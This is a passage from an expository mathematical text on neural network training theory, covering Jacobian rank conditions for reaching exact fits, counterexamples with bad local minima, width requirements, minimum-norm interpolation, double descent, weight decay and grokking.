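Weight decay, which adds a multiple of the squared weight norm to the loss, always restores a minimum but leaves some training error. For the logistic loss with a single sample, adding 0.0005w² stops the weight at about 5.2, where the loss is still 0.005. Le and colleagues observed this trade-off in a ReLU network with 100 inputs, 100 hidden units and 100 outputs. They forced the hidden weight matrix to be upper triangular and the readout lower triangular, and trained the network to reverse the order of its inputs.

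In two dimensions, swapping two numbers requires the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). A lower triangular matrix times an upper triangular matrix can't equal it, because the top left entry of their product is the product of two numbers that must both be nonzero. They can produce the matrix with rows (h, 1) and (1, 0) for any h > 0, but then at least one of their entries must have size 1/√h or more, which grows without limit as h shrinks. In the experiment, the weight norms kept growing when training used no weight decay. Weight decay stopped the growth but left a higher training loss.

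## Whether training reaches an exact fit that exists

Even when some finite weights fit the training data exactly, gradient descent may not reach them, because it only follows the slope of the loss from its starting point. For a single layer, the rank of X and a lower bound on the activation's slope were enough to guarantee that it reaches an exact fit. For a network with hidden layers, the guarantee depends on the Jacobian instead.

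### The Jacobian criterion

Let e be the vector of all nq training errors and J the Jacobian, which has nq rows and one column for each of the P trained weights. Since L = ½‖e‖², the chain rule gives

∇L = Jᵀe.

At a stationary point, Jᵀe = 0. If J has rank nq there, the columns of Jᵀ are linearly independent, so e = 0 and the weights fit the data exactly.

The same formula gives a rate. Let s be the smallest singular value of J, defined as for X. Then ‖∇L‖² ≥ s²‖e‖² = 2s²L. If s stays above some positive number c along the whole path, gradient descent with very small steps satisfies

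L(t) ≤ L(0)e^(−2c²t).

The existence of an exact fit does not guarantee that c exists, because J changes with the weights. For example, suppose a network has two weights, v and w, and outputs vw when the input is 1. If the target is 1, the loss is L = ½(vw − 1)². *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses this loss, without the factor ½, as its first example. The fit is exact at every point where vw = 1. The Jacobian is (w, v), so s² = v² + w², which is zero at the origin, a saddle point with loss ½.

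Gradient descent with very small steps keeps v² − w² constant, so s² never falls below |v² − w²|. From (2, 0), the loss shrinks at least as fast as e^(−8t). From (1, −0.99), the loss is only guaranteed to shrink as fast as e^(−0.04t), because the path passes close to the saddle. From (1, −1), the path converges to the saddle and never reaches an exact fit.

For wide enough networks with smooth activations, J has rank n at almost all weights, as described earlier. That still leaves room for s to shrink towards zero during training. One way to exclude this is to show that training ends before J has changed much. Suppose that s = s₀ and e = e₀ at the start, and that moving the weights by a distance r changes J by at most Kr. Within a distance s₀/(2K) of the start, s is then at least s₀/2. While the weights stay in this region, ‖e‖ falls by at least s₀/2 for each unit of distance they travel,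 so they travel at most 2‖e₀‖/s₀ in total. If

‖e₀‖ < s₀²/(4K),

they never leave the region, and training converges to an exact fit. This condition involves only the starting point and the constant K, and it also proves that an exact fit exists. In the two-weight network K = 1, so the condition holds at (3, 0), where 1 < 9/4, but not at (1, −1), where the error is 2 and the right-hand side is ½.

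### The 1995 argument for wide networks

Yu and Chen (1995), in *On the local minima free condition of back-propagation learning*, claimed that wide networks have no bad local minima, meaning local minima that are not global. They considered the squared loss and one hidden layer of at least n sigmoid units, and assumed that some input coordinate takes a different value on every sample. Nguyen and Hein cited the claim as an established result and set out to generalise it. Golikov (2020), in *Notes on Deep Learning Theory*, a set of lecture notes, presents the proof as follows, with W for the hidden weights and V for the readout:

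1. Let (W, V) be a local minimum. For fixed W the loss is convex in V, so V is the best readout for these hidden weights.
2. If the feature matrix Φ has rank n, the best readout fits every target, so the loss is zero.
3. Suppose instead that the loss is positive. Then Φ has rank below n. Almost all hidden weights give rank n, so some W′ arbitrarily close to W does.
4. Start at (W′, V) and train only the readout. The loss goes to zero. Since it is positive everywhere near (W, V), the weights must travel some minimum distance, however close W′ is to W.
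5. A tiny displacement from (W, V) therefore sends the weights far away. Golikov concludes that (W, V) is unstable and cannot be a local minimum.

Step 5 does not follow, because a local minimum only requires that no nearby point has a lower loss. The loss at (W′, V) can be slightly higher than at (W, V), and the path from there may drop below the original loss only after it has left the neighbourhood. Sun and colleagues locate the error in this step. Yu and Chen had shown that an arbitrarily small displacement from any point reaches the start of a strictly decreasing path to a global minimum, but a loss with this property can still have bad local minima.

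We can see this in a simpler version of an example that Sun and colleagues plot. It has one sample, with input 1 and target −1, and one hidden unit with σ(z) = z², input weight w, output weight v and no bias. The loss is ½(vw² + 1)². At v = 1 and w = 0 the loss is ½, and no nearby point has a lower loss, because vw² can't be negative while v is positive. But v = −1 and w = 1 fit the sample exactly.

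Steps 1 to 4 all hold here. Moving w to 0.1 raises the loss to 0.51 and gives Φ rank 1. Training only the readout then takes v from 1 to −100, where the loss is zero, but the loss falls below ½ only once v is negative. Training both weights from the same point instead returns the hidden weight w to 0, with v ending at about 0.9975 and the loss at ½. The instability in step 5 therefore depends on freezing the hidden weights.

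### A bad local minimum at any width

The quadratic example refutes the argument but not the claim, which was about sigmoid units. Ding, Li and Sun refuted the claim itself in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*. A small case of their construction has three samples, with inputs −1, 0 and 1 and targets 0, 3 and 0.

By the interpolation theorem, an exact fit exists for a network of m ≥ 3 logistic units with biases. Suppose every unit has hidden weight 0, bias −ln 3 and readout weight 4/m. Each unit then outputs ¼ on every sample, so the network outputs 1 everywhere. The errors are (1, −2, 1) and the loss is 3.

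No small change to the weights lowers this loss. The logistic function curves upwards wherever its argument is negative. After a small change, all weighted sums are still negative and all readout weights are still positive, so the network's output f is a convex function of x on this range. Therefore

f(−1) − 2f(0) + f(1) ≥ 0.

If c is the change in the three outputs, the new squared error is 6 + 2(c₁ − 2c₂ + c₃) + ‖c‖². The bracket equals f(−1) − 2f(0) + f(1), because the original outputs were all equal. The squared error is therefore at least 6 for any number of hidden units.

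The Jacobian criterion does not apply at this point. All units are identical, so every column of J is a multiple of (1, 1, 1) or (−1, 0, 1), and J has rank 2 even though the network has 3m weights. The errors are perpendicular to both vectors.

Because the loss is an analytic function of the weights, gradient descent with very small steps ends at the same loss as this local minimum if it starts close enough to it. Unlike the starting weights that lead to the saddle in the two-weight network, these starting weights form a set with positive volume. A random start therefore has a positive, though possibly very small, probability of ending at loss 3.

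### How general the counterexamples are

Ding, Li and Sun proved three theorems that trade off the conditions on the network against those on the data.

| Activation | Network | Inputs | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| smooth and curved near some point, such as sigmoid or softplus | any depth, at least two units in the last hidden layer | generic, with d²/2 + 3d/2 < n | chosen to suit the inputs |
| logistic sigmoid | one hidden layer, m ≥ n | generic single numbers, n ≥ 6 | a set of positive measure |
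| linear on some interval, such as ReLU | any depth, every hidden layer wider than the input | generic, n > d + 1 | generic |

The first theorem generalises the three-sample example. The errors must be perpendicular to the vector of ones, to each input coordinate and to each product of two different coordinates. Their inner products with the squared coordinates must all have the same prescribed sign. These conditions involve d²/2 + 3d/2 + 1 vectors, which can be linearly independent only if n is at least that large. With 60,000 samples, the theorem covers inputs with up to 344 entries, so it does not cover MNIST images, which have 784 pixels.

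These conditions restrict the targets to a set of measure zero. In the example, if the third target is changed to 0.01, the errors are no longer perpendicular to the inputs. The minimum is flat in some directions, so a small tilt of the loss surface can remove it.

The second theorem avoids this fragility by merging all hidden units into one. For suitable targets, the single-unit network has a strict local minimum, a point with lower loss than every other point nearby. Such a minimum persists under small changes to the data. Ding, Li and Sun then split the unit into m copies that divide its readout weight among them, and showed that the result is a local minimum of the wide network.

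The third theorem is the simplest to explain. If the biases place every weighted sum on a straight piece of the activation, the network acts as a linear layer with a bias. Small changes keep the network linear, so if it is already the best such layer, none of them improves it. For the XOR data, four ReLU units that are active on all four inputs can at best output ½ everywhere. This is a local minimum with loss ½, although four units can fit XOR exactly. Since the theorem covers generic targets, a wide ReLU network has such a minimum for almost every data set with n > d + 1. The theorem does not establish how often training ends there.

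With only one or two samples, wide networks can be free of bad local minima. For two different scalar inputs and at least two logistic units with biases, this follows from the Jacobian criterion whenever some unit has a nonzero readout weight. The derivatives of that unit's outputs with respect to its weight and bias are proportional to (σ′(z₁)x₁, σ′(z₂)x₂) and (σ′(z₁), σ′(z₂)). These are linearly independent because x₁ ≠ x₂, so J has rank 2. If all readout weights are zero, changing the hidden weights doesn't change the loss, so neither does the displacement in step 3 of Yu and Chen's argument. The decreasing path therefore starts at the original loss, and there are points with lower loss arbitrarily close by. With three samples, two derivative vectors no longer span the space of errors.

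### Local minima without basins

Li, Ding and Sun (2020) proved a weaker form of Yu and Chen's claim in *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks*. They defined a basin as a closed and bounded set of weights such that every point just outside it has a higher loss than every point in it, and called a basin bad if it contains no global minimum. They proved that no bad basins exist if the last hidden layer has at least n units, the activations are continuous, the loss is convex in the outputs, and some input coordinate has a different value in every sample.

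Their proof keeps the correct part of the 1995 argument. If a bad basin existed, we could draw a boundary around it on which the loss is higher by at least some ε. We could then move a point of the basin so slightly that its loss rises by less than ε/2. For suitable smooth activations, we can choose this move so that Φ gets rank n, and a strictly decreasing path then leads from the new point to a global minimum. The path would have to cross the boundary, where the loss is higher than at its start. A strictly decreasing path can't do this, so there is no bad basin. Li and colleagues extend the result to ReLU and all other continuous activations by approximating them with suitable smooth ones.

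The local minimum with targets 0, 3 and 0 is therefore part of a plateau, and the loss can be lowered from another point on it. We can raise all biases from −ln 3 to ln 3 while lowering the readout weights from 4/m to 4/(3m) so that the output stays at 1 and the loss at 3. The logistic function curves downwards at the new biases, so if m is even, setting half of the hidden weights to 1 and half to −1 changes the outputs to 0.94, 1 and 0.94 and lowers the loss to 2.89.

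Sun and colleagues mention the conjecture that training avoids bad local minima because they lack a basin and so can't be strong attractors. In the example, though, the gradient is zero along the plateau, so gradient descent does not move towards the exit. The random steps of SGD might carry the weights there, but the theorem does not cover SGD.

The width n is sharp in the sense that, for any n distinct scalar inputs, Li and colleagues constructed an activation and targets for which a network with n − 1 units has a strict bad local minimum, a basin consisting of a single point. They also gave an example with a standard activation, using a single swish unit without a bias, inputs 0.1, 2 and 3, and targets of about −99.95, −1.18 and 6.51. The loss is about 5,011 at the strict local minimum w = v = 1, but about 22 at w = −30 and v = 702.5.

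For deeper networks, the wide layer can come earlier if the later layers never get wider and have monotone activations. Golikov presents a related theorem that Nguyen proved in 2019. Suppose the activation is strictly monotone and takes every real value, as leaky ReLU does. Suppose also that one layer's outputs on the training samples have rank n, and that each later layer has fewer units than the one before. Then the weights with a loss below any given level form a single connected set. In the proof, we first move to weights whose later layers have full rank, without changing the loss. We can then invert the network layer by layer to find first-layer weights that give any desired outputs. Moving the outputs in a straight line towards the targets never raises the loss, because the loss is convex in the outputs.

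### Conditions on a single critical point

Nguyen and Hein give conditions that we can check at any weights where training has stopped. Let F be the matrix of one hidden layer's outputs on the training samples. If the activation is strictly increasing, a critical point is a global minimum when

- [F, **1**] has rank n, and
- every weight matrix after the one that acts on F has full column rank (in their notation, with one column per unit of the next layer).

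As with a single layer, rank n makes the derivatives of the loss with respect to the next layer's weighted sums zero. Each later layer multiplies the derivatives by a nonzero slope and a full-rank matrix, so zero derivatives in one layer imply zero derivatives in the next, up to the output. With one hidden layer, the second condition holds automatically. In the three-sample example, [Φ, **1**] has rank 1, so the first condition fails, as it must.

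The first condition requires at least n − 1 units in one layer, which few networks have. Nguyen and Hein cite one network with 10,000 hidden units for 50,000 samples and another with 400,000 for 1.1 million, both below n − 1. The second condition rules out layers that get wider after F.

They conjectured that, for linearly independent inputs, all local minima are global even if some weight matrices have low rank. They reasoned that full-rank matrices exist arbitrarily close by and should allow the loss to decrease further. The same inference failed in step 5, so the conjecture needs a different proof.

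In *No bad local minima*, Soudry and Carmon (2016) studied networks with one output and one hidden layer of leaky ReLU units, with random noise that rescales the slopes during training, similar to dropout. If md ≥ n, then for almost every data set and choice of noise, every local minimum at which the loss is differentiable has zero loss. This again follows from the rank of the Jacobian. Its part for the hidden weights has n rows and md columns, and the noise makes it generic enough to have rank n.

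This result does not show that an exact fit exists, because there may be no differentiable minimum. For example, take two leaky ReLU units with slope 0.1 for negative inputs, no biases and both readout weights fixed at 1. Let the inputs be 1 and −1, both with target −1. The two outputs add up to 0.9(|w₁| + |w₂|), which is never negative, so they can't both be −1. The lowest loss is 1, at w₁ = w₂ = 0, where each unit has a kink. The loss has no differentiable local minima, so the statement that all of them have zero loss is vacuously true.

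### Convergence guarantees and the widths they need

The condition ‖e₀‖ < s₀²/(4K) helps explain why convergence theorems often assume wide networks. Suppose each of m smooth hidden units has a random readout weight of size about 1/√m. As m grows, s₀ approaches a fixed number, which is positive for suitable inputs, while K shrinks like 1/√m. The condition therefore holds for large enough m. In the infinite-width limit, the Jacobian stays constant throughout training.

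Such proofs can require enormous widths. Ding, Li and Sun report that the early theorems for very wide networks needed on the order of n⁶ units or more, which is about 5 × 10²⁸ for 60,000 samples. They also note that the weights in these proofs barely change, so training resembles fitting a linear model, and they cite numerical evidence that practical training behaves differently.

Freezing the hidden weights keeps the Jacobian equal to Φ, so n units are enough for a guarantee whenever Φ has rank n.

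Linearly independent inputs also reduce the required width. With one output and a fixed readout v, adding up the hidden units' rescaled copies of X in J gives

s² ≥ s_X² · minᵢ Σⱼ vⱼ²σ′(zᵢⱼ)²,

where s_X is the smallest singular value of X and zᵢⱼ is the weighted sum of unit j on sample i. The bound is positive if every sample has at least one unit with a nonzero slope and readout weight. Since m random ReLU units without biases are all inactive on a given sample with probability 2⁻ᵐ, the probability that some sample starts with no active unit is at most n/2ᵐ. For 1,000 samples and 20 units, that is about 0.1%. Chen, Vanden-Eijnden and Bruna, whose proof keeps enough units active, obtained exponential convergence for wide networks in this setting, with hidden weights that can move substantially. They also treated a deeper model in which training changes only the second-to-last layer. There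 the loss converges exponentially whatever the input dimension.

Nguyen and Mondelli (2020), in *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer Followed by Pyramidal Topology*, reduced the requirement for deep networks to a single wide layer. The first hidden layer needs n units, where n is the number of training samples. The widths of the later layers need not grow with n, as long as no layer is wider than the one before it. The theorem depends on suitable starting weights. For a standard random initialisation, their proof needs a first layer with on the order of n² units, or 3.6 billion for 60,000 samples.

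### Narrow networks and ReLU regions

Li and colleagues note that pruning, which removes weights from a trained network, often leaves a small network that performs well. This suggests that good weights exist for many small networks but are hard to find. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested this for networks with fewer than n hidden units. They identified a region of weights without bad stationary points, but gradient descent may leave it. They therefore compared ordinary SGD with a projected method, which moves the weights back whenever a step takes them outside the region. The projected method trained narrow networks significantly better. They show that the stationary points of the constrained problem are nearly global minima, but they do not prove that the projected method converges to one.

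A ReLU network divides the space of weights into activation regions, within which each unit stays active on the same samples. In *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape*, Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues (2023) proved that most regions of a mildly overparameterized network, by both count and volume, contain no bad local minima. For scalar inputs, most regions also contain exact fits. In their experiments, the share of regions with a full-rank Jacobian rose sharply once the network had enough parameters.

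We can count the smallest interesting case by hand. With three distinct scalar inputs, a ReLU unit with a bias has six possible sets of active samples: none, all, the first, the first two, the last two and the last. Of the 6ᵐ combinations for m units, the Jacobian with respect to the hidden weights and biases has rank 3 in

6ᵐ − 3ᵐ⁺¹ + 2ᵐ + 1,

provided no readout weight is zero.

| Hidden units m | Share of combinations with rank 3 |
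|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 5 | 91% |
| 10 | 99.7% |

If the Jacobian has rank 3 throughout a region, the region contains no bad differentiable minima, but it may not contain an exact fit. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, suppose one unit is active only on the first sample and another only on the last two. The Jacobian has rank 3, but the second unit's output on the third sample is always at least twice its output on the second, so no weights in this region fit the targets 1, 1 and 1. Training has to cross into another region to fit them.

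### How depth can lower the Jacobian's rank

Adding layers can make an exact fit harder to reach, even when the fit exists without them. Chen and Moore studied this for linearly independent inputs with d > n, where a single linear layer can already fit the data exactly. Adding one hidden layer makes the fit only a little harder to reach if the activation's slope is never zero. With one output, the Jacobian has rank n unless all readout weights are zero, and training is unlikely to make them all exactly zero.

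Each further layer adds ways for J to lose rank. If a ReLU layer is inactive on every sample, the network gives the same output for all of them. The rows of J are then identical, so its rank is at most 1. Setting all weights to zero has the same effect with any activation. Chen and Moore prove that neither can happen if the slopes are never zero and all weight matrices after the first have full rank. J then has rank n whenever X does. These conditions hold in a neighbourhood of the exact fits they construct, but the proof does not show that training stays in the region where they hold.

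For a smooth activation whose slope is never zero, the rank-deficient weights typically form a set of measure zero. Chen and Moore note that gradient descent with finite steps will almost surely jump over such a set. But they warn that its path afterwards may no longer resemble the idealised path with very small steps that most convergence proofs describe.

Training can also be slow even at full rank. The gradient for the first layer contains one slope factor for each hidden layer, and Chen and Moore point out that the product of these factors can become extremely small. Small weights have a similar effect. For example, a chain of k linear units, each with weight ½, has a Jacobian of rank 1 on a single sample with input 1 and target 1. This is the required rank, and s² = k/4^(k−1). For two layers s² is 0.5, and for ten layers it is about 0.00004, so the loss of the ten-layer chain initially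 falls about 13,000 times more slowly relative to its size.

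## How the ratio of width to samples sets the size of the weights and the error on new data

Full rank guarantees that an exact fit exists, but not that its weights are small or stable. Their size and stability depend on the smallest singular value s of X. The minimum-norm solution has length at most ‖y‖/s, and changing the targets by a vector δ can change the weights by as much as ‖δ‖/s.

For the earlier inputs (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2.001), s is about 0.00033. If a linear layer fits them exactly, raising the third target by 0.001 changes each of the three weights by 1. A small change to the inputs can also lower the rank of X. *What Is a Rank-Revealing Factorization?* (2021) explains that s is the distance from X to the nearest matrix of lower rank, measured by the largest singular value of the difference.

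### The size of the minimum-norm solution

Suppose d > n and the entries of X are independent standard normal numbers. For large matrices, s is then approximately √d − √n, so a layer with barely more input dimensions than samples has a small s. The approximation is too low when d is very close to n. At d = n it gives zero, but s is typically of order 1/√n.

For d ≥ n + 2, the average squared length of the minimum-norm solution is

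‖y‖²/(d − n − 1).

*Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) derives this average from the distribution of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. We can also derive it geometrically. Rotating X doesn't change its distribution, so only the length of y matters, and we can assume that the first target is ‖y‖ and the others are zero. The weights must then be perpendicular to the other n − 1 inputs. The shortest such weights point along the part of the first input that is perpendicular to the others. If this part has length r, the weights have length ‖y‖/r. Since r² is a sum of d − n + 1 squared standard normal numbers, the average of 1/r² is 1/(d − n − 1).

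The table gives the results for n = 100. The last column assumes targets of 1 and −1, for which ‖y‖² = 100.

| Input dimension d | √d − √n | Average squared length | With targets of 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 0.10 | ‖y‖² | 100 |
| 110 | 0.49 | ‖y‖²/9 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 4.14 | ‖y‖²/99 | 1.01 |

At d = n and d = n + 1, the average squared length of the weights is infinite because rare, almost singular matrices dominate it. Every exact fit still has finite weights with probability one. At d = n, half of all draws have a squared length below about 2.2‖y‖².

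*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) explains why the weights shrink as d grows. With more columns, the layer can spread the same output over more weights, as in the earlier example where the weights (1, 1) had half the sum of squares of (2, 0).

### Hidden units in place of input dimensions

The same reasoning applies to a readout on fixed hidden units, with Φ in place of X and m in place of d. For one output, the squared length of the minimum-norm readout is yᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹y. However, the entries of Φ are not independent normal numbers. Similar inputs produce similar rows, and ReLU outputs are never negative, so all rows share a component.

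Widening the layer therefore helps less than the Gaussian formula suggests. For fixed inputs, ΦΦᵀ/m approaches the matrix H from the random-feature width bound, so the squared length of the weights approaches yᵀH⁻¹y/m if H is invertible. The weights keep shrinking as m grows, but the condition number of ΦΦᵀ, the ratio of its largest to smallest eigenvalue, approaches that of H, whereas in the Gaussian model the condition number of XXᵀ approaches 1 as d grows. For the ten perpendicular inputs considered earlier, XXᵀ has condition number 1, but H has condition number 5.7 with ReLU units.

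Benson and colleagues measured the condition number on four data sets. With ReLU units, the condition number was close to that of H once m exceeded about 10n, and further widening made little difference. They then trained only the readout on 97 prostate cancer records, with 200 hidden units per record. Gradient descent needed over a million steps to converge with ReLU, but tens of thousands with an activation they designed to improve the conditioning. With swish, it had not converged after ten million steps.

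For some random hidden layers, the error on new data approaches that of a Gaussian model with m input dimensions. Hastie and colleagues proved this for normally distributed inputs and hidden weights and an activation with no linear part, such as a suitably scaled and shifted absolute value.

### Testing rank on a computer

Rounding errors usually turn a singular value of exactly zero into a tiny positive number, so software has to treat small singular values as zero. NumPy, a numerical library for Python, counts the singular values above the tolerance

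(largest singular value) × max(n, d) × ε,

where ε is the relative precision of the number format, about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision and 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ in single precision. We can use this to test for an exact fit:

1. Compute the singular values of X directly, in double precision. Forming XXᵀ first squares them, which can push small ones below the rounding error.
2. Choose a tolerance. NumPy's default only allows for rounding, so its documentation suggests a tolerance near the measurement uncertainty if that is larger.
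3. Count the singular values above the tolerance. The count is reliable only if there is a clear gap around the tolerance, since otherwise a slightly different tolerance gives a different rank.
4. For particular targets, compute w = X⁺y and compare ‖Xw − y‖ with the expected rounding error, which is roughly ε(‖X‖‖w‖ + ‖y‖), where ‖X‖ is the largest singular value.

The three inputs above have singular values of about 3, 1 and 0.00033. With the default tolerance in double precision, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, the rank is 3. But if each input entry is only accurate to 0.001, a tolerance of 0.001 gives rank 2, and the large weights of the exact fit mostly reflect measurement error.

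Precision matters more for large matrices. For 50,000 images in single precision, the default tolerance is about 0.6% of the largest singular value, so the rank test can miss many directions the layer could use.

The manual entry for *rank (A)*, a function in the numerical computing program Octave, gives the earlier test for one set of targets, which compares the ranks of X and [X, y]. The residual in step 4 also measures how far the best fit is from exact. For the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the residual is at most about 10⁻¹⁵ with targets (1, 2, 3) and 0.58 with targets (1, 2, 4).

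### Weight decay leaves a training error

Weight decay of strength λ replaces the loss of a linear layer with

½‖Xw − y‖² + ½λ‖w‖².

At the minimum, the gradient Xᵀ(Xw − y) + λw is zero, so w = Xᵀa with a = (y − Xw)/λ. Substituting this expression for w gives λa = y − XXᵀa, and therefore a = (XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y. The remaining error is

y − Xw = λ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y.

This is never zero if λ > 0 and y is not zero, even when X has rank n. At an exact fit, the gradient of the data loss is zero but the penalty has gradient λw, so shrinking the weights slightly lowers the penalised objective. An exact fit therefore can't be a minimum. The same argument applies to any network with differentiable outputs if the penalty covers all its trained weights and the exact fit has some nonzero weights.

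Weight decay mainly affects the directions with small singular values. At strength λ, it leaves a fraction λ/(sᵢ² + λ) of the error in the direction with singular value sᵢ. For the inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), whose squared singular values are 3 and 1, λ = 0.1 leaves about 3% of the error in the first direction and 9% in the second. With the third input (1, 1, 2.001) added, even λ = 0.0001 leaves 99.9% of the error in the direction with the smallest singular value.

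To find out whether weight decay is causing a positive training error, we can lower λ and train to convergence again. If X has rank n, a tenfold reduction in λ lowers the error about tenfold once λ is well below s². If no exact fit exists, the error levels off above zero.

The result depends on squaring the error. In *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026) study the unsquared loss ‖Xw − y‖ with a penalty proportional to a norm of w. If the penalty is weak enough, the minimum is still an exact fit. For one sample with input 1 and target 1, |w − 1| + λ|w| has its minimum at w = 1 for every λ below 1. If both terms are squared, the minimum is at w = 1/(1 + λ).

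### Which exact fit gradient descent selects

If gradient descent with very small steps fits a single unit's training data exactly, it reaches the exact fit closest to its starting weights. For a linear layer of rank n, this holds for any step size below 2 divided by the square of the largest singular value, so training from w = 0 gives the minimum-norm solution X⁺y.

The starting weights can therefore affect the outputs on new data. For example, with the single input (1, 0) and target 1, training from the weights (0, 5) leads to (1, 5) instead of the minimum-norm solution (1, 0). Both solutions fit the sample exactly, but their outputs for the new input (0, 1) are 5 and 0.

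Benson and colleagues proved the corresponding result for a readout on fixed hidden units. If the hidden weights also change, the result applies only when the network stays close to its linear approximation around the starting weights. Hastie and colleagues describe this case, where the change in the weights, rather than the weights themselves, has minimum norm.

The minimum-norm solution is also the limit of the weight-decay solution as λ approaches zero. Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect to weight decay. After k steps of size η, the error in the direction of singular value sᵢ is (1 − ηsᵢ²)ᵏ times its initial value, so training fits the directions with large singular values first.

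### Label noise and the error on new data

We can't predict the error on new data just from knowing that an exact fit exists. We also need assumptions about how the data are generated and which exact fit results from training.

Belkin and colleagues calculated the error of the minimum-norm solution when the inputs are standard normal and the targets are y = Xw* + e, where w* holds the true weights and e is independent noise with variance v. The weights are

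X⁺y = X⁺Xw* + X⁺e.

For a new input with independent standard normal entries, an error in the weights causes an average squared prediction error equal to the squared length of the weight error. The label noise e therefore contributes ‖X⁺e‖².

If d > n, X⁺e is the minimum-norm solution for the targets e, so its average squared length is the average of ‖e‖², which is nv, divided by d − n − 1. If d < n, the average of ‖X⁺e‖² is v times the average trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of (XᵀX)⁻¹. This matrix has d diagonal entries. By the same argument as before with the roles of rows and columns exchanged, each has the average 1/(n − d − 1). The noise part of the error is therefore

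- vd/(n − d − 1) if d ≤ n − 2,
- infinite if d is n − 1, n or n + 1,
- vn/(d − n − 1) if d ≥ n + 2.

Noise in the new target adds another v, whatever the weights are.

If d > n, the fit also misses part of the true weights. X⁺Xw* is the part of w* in the span of the n inputs, and on average it accounts for n/d of the squared length of w*. The remaining 1 − n/d adds to the error. The table shows both parts for n = 100.

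| Input dimension d | Error from label noise | Share of ‖w*‖² missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02v | 0% |
| 90 | 10v | 0% |
| 98 | 98v | 0% |
| 102 | 100v | 2% |
| 110 | 11.1v | 9% |
| 200 | 1.01v | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.11v | 90% |

The peak occurs where an exact fit first becomes possible. With d just above n, the layer has to fit the noise exactly but has little freedom in how it does so, and the small singular values make the weights large. More dimensions allow smaller weights, so the noise has less effect on new outputs.

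Double descent is the pattern in which the error falls, rises to a peak near d = n and then falls again. Researchers observed the peak long before the pattern had this name. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) credits Opper and colleagues with an early theoretical result and Duin with the first similar curves on real data. It also points out that the peak appears when the number of samples changes. With d = 110, going from 50 to 100 samples raises the noise part from 0.85v to 11.1v, and it falls again only with many more samples, to 1.24v at n = 200.

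### When extra dimensions reduce the total error

Beyond the peak, the part of the error caused by noise always falls, but the total error may not fall below its minimum before the peak. Hastie and colleagues show that if the layer has access to every relevant input and no direction is special, the lowest error occurs at d < n. As d/n grows with ‖w*‖ fixed, the error of the minimum-norm solution approaches that of a layer that always outputs zero.

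Extra dimensions can help more when they carry information that the layer previously lacked. In the model of Belkin and colleagues, the targets depend on 100 features, but the layer receives only p of them, and the missing features act as additional noise. With 40 samples, ‖w*‖² = 1, v = 0.04 and the p features chosen at random, the average squared error, including the noise in the new target, is 1.04 with no features, about 25 with 38 or 42, and 0.67 with all 100. It is therefore best to use all 100 features, far more than the 40 needed to fit the training data exactly.

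This advantage depends on not knowing which features matter. Belkin and colleagues also considered adding features in order of importance, with squared weights proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Their formula then gives the lowest error, about 0.12, with the 14 most important features. Using all 100 still gives an error of 0.67.

Hastie and colleagues show that, when the inputs vary equally in all directions, the best weight decay strength λ is above zero, gives a lower error than the exact fit at every ratio d/n, and removes the double descent. Cross-validation, which chooses λ by testing on samples held out from training, gives this best λ in the limit of large data sets. The exact fit can be best if the true weights lie mainly along the directions in which the inputs vary most. In their model of this case, many observed features are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables, so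 each new feature adds information about the same variables.

These formulas describe idealised data. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) starts from the Gaussian case but cautions that Gaussian features amount to white noise and are often of little practical use. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) extends the formulas to noisy data with features built from waves of different frequencies.

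### A threshold that depends on the labels

A linear layer with generic inputs can fit arbitrary targets exactly only when n is at most d. In *The Nuclear Route*, Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025) found that the threshold for an exact fit can depend on the targets in a network with one hidden layer of quadratic units. They fixed all readout weights at the same positive value and trained the hidden weights, with at least as many hidden units as input dimensions. They generated the targets by adding noise to the outputs of a second quadratic network with m* units and random weights.

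The network's output depends on the hidden weights only through the d by d matrix S = WWᵀ, where the columns of W hold the units' weights. A symmetric matrix of this size has about d²/2 free entries, which would suggest a threshold of d²/2 samples. But S can't have negative eigenvalues, and this restriction lowers the threshold. For d = 100, the results for large networks give approximately:

| Targets | Samples up to which noisy targets have an exact fit |
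|---|---|
| almost entirely noise | 2,500 |
| 20 target units, almost no noise | 3,400 |
| at least 100 target units, almost no noise | 5,000 |

Increasing the width from 100 to 1,000 hidden units multiplies the number of trained weights by ten but does not change these thresholds, because the set of possible matrices S stays the same. With weak weight decay and noisy labels, the error on new data peaks at the threshold, as it does for a linear layer.

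Weight decay favours matrices S with few nonzero eigenvalues, because it penalises the sum of the squared hidden weights, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues of S. A network with few hidden units can produce such a matrix. If the labels have no noise and m* is very small compared with d, training with vanishing weight decay recovers the target function from about 3m*d samples. Many other exact fits still exist at that sample size, since the exact fit becomes unique only at d²/4 samples or more.

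### Grokking and the choice of norm

Grokking is an improvement on new data that comes long after a network has fitted its training data almost exactly. The linear example with input (1, 0) and starting weights (0, 5) shows one way this can happen. With weight decay of strength 0.001 and very small steps, the first weight comes within 0.01 of its final value by time 5. The second weight has no effect on the training error and decays as 5e^(−0.001t), so it reaches 0.1 only at about t = 3,900. If the true weights are (1, 0), the error on new data remains large for most of that time.

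Kur and colleagues study how the norm that training minimises affects how much the error on new data can change near an exact fit. For one sample with input (2, 1) and target 2, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights is (0.8, 0.4), while the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights is (1, 0). If the true weights are (1, 0), only the second fit gives correct outputs on new data.

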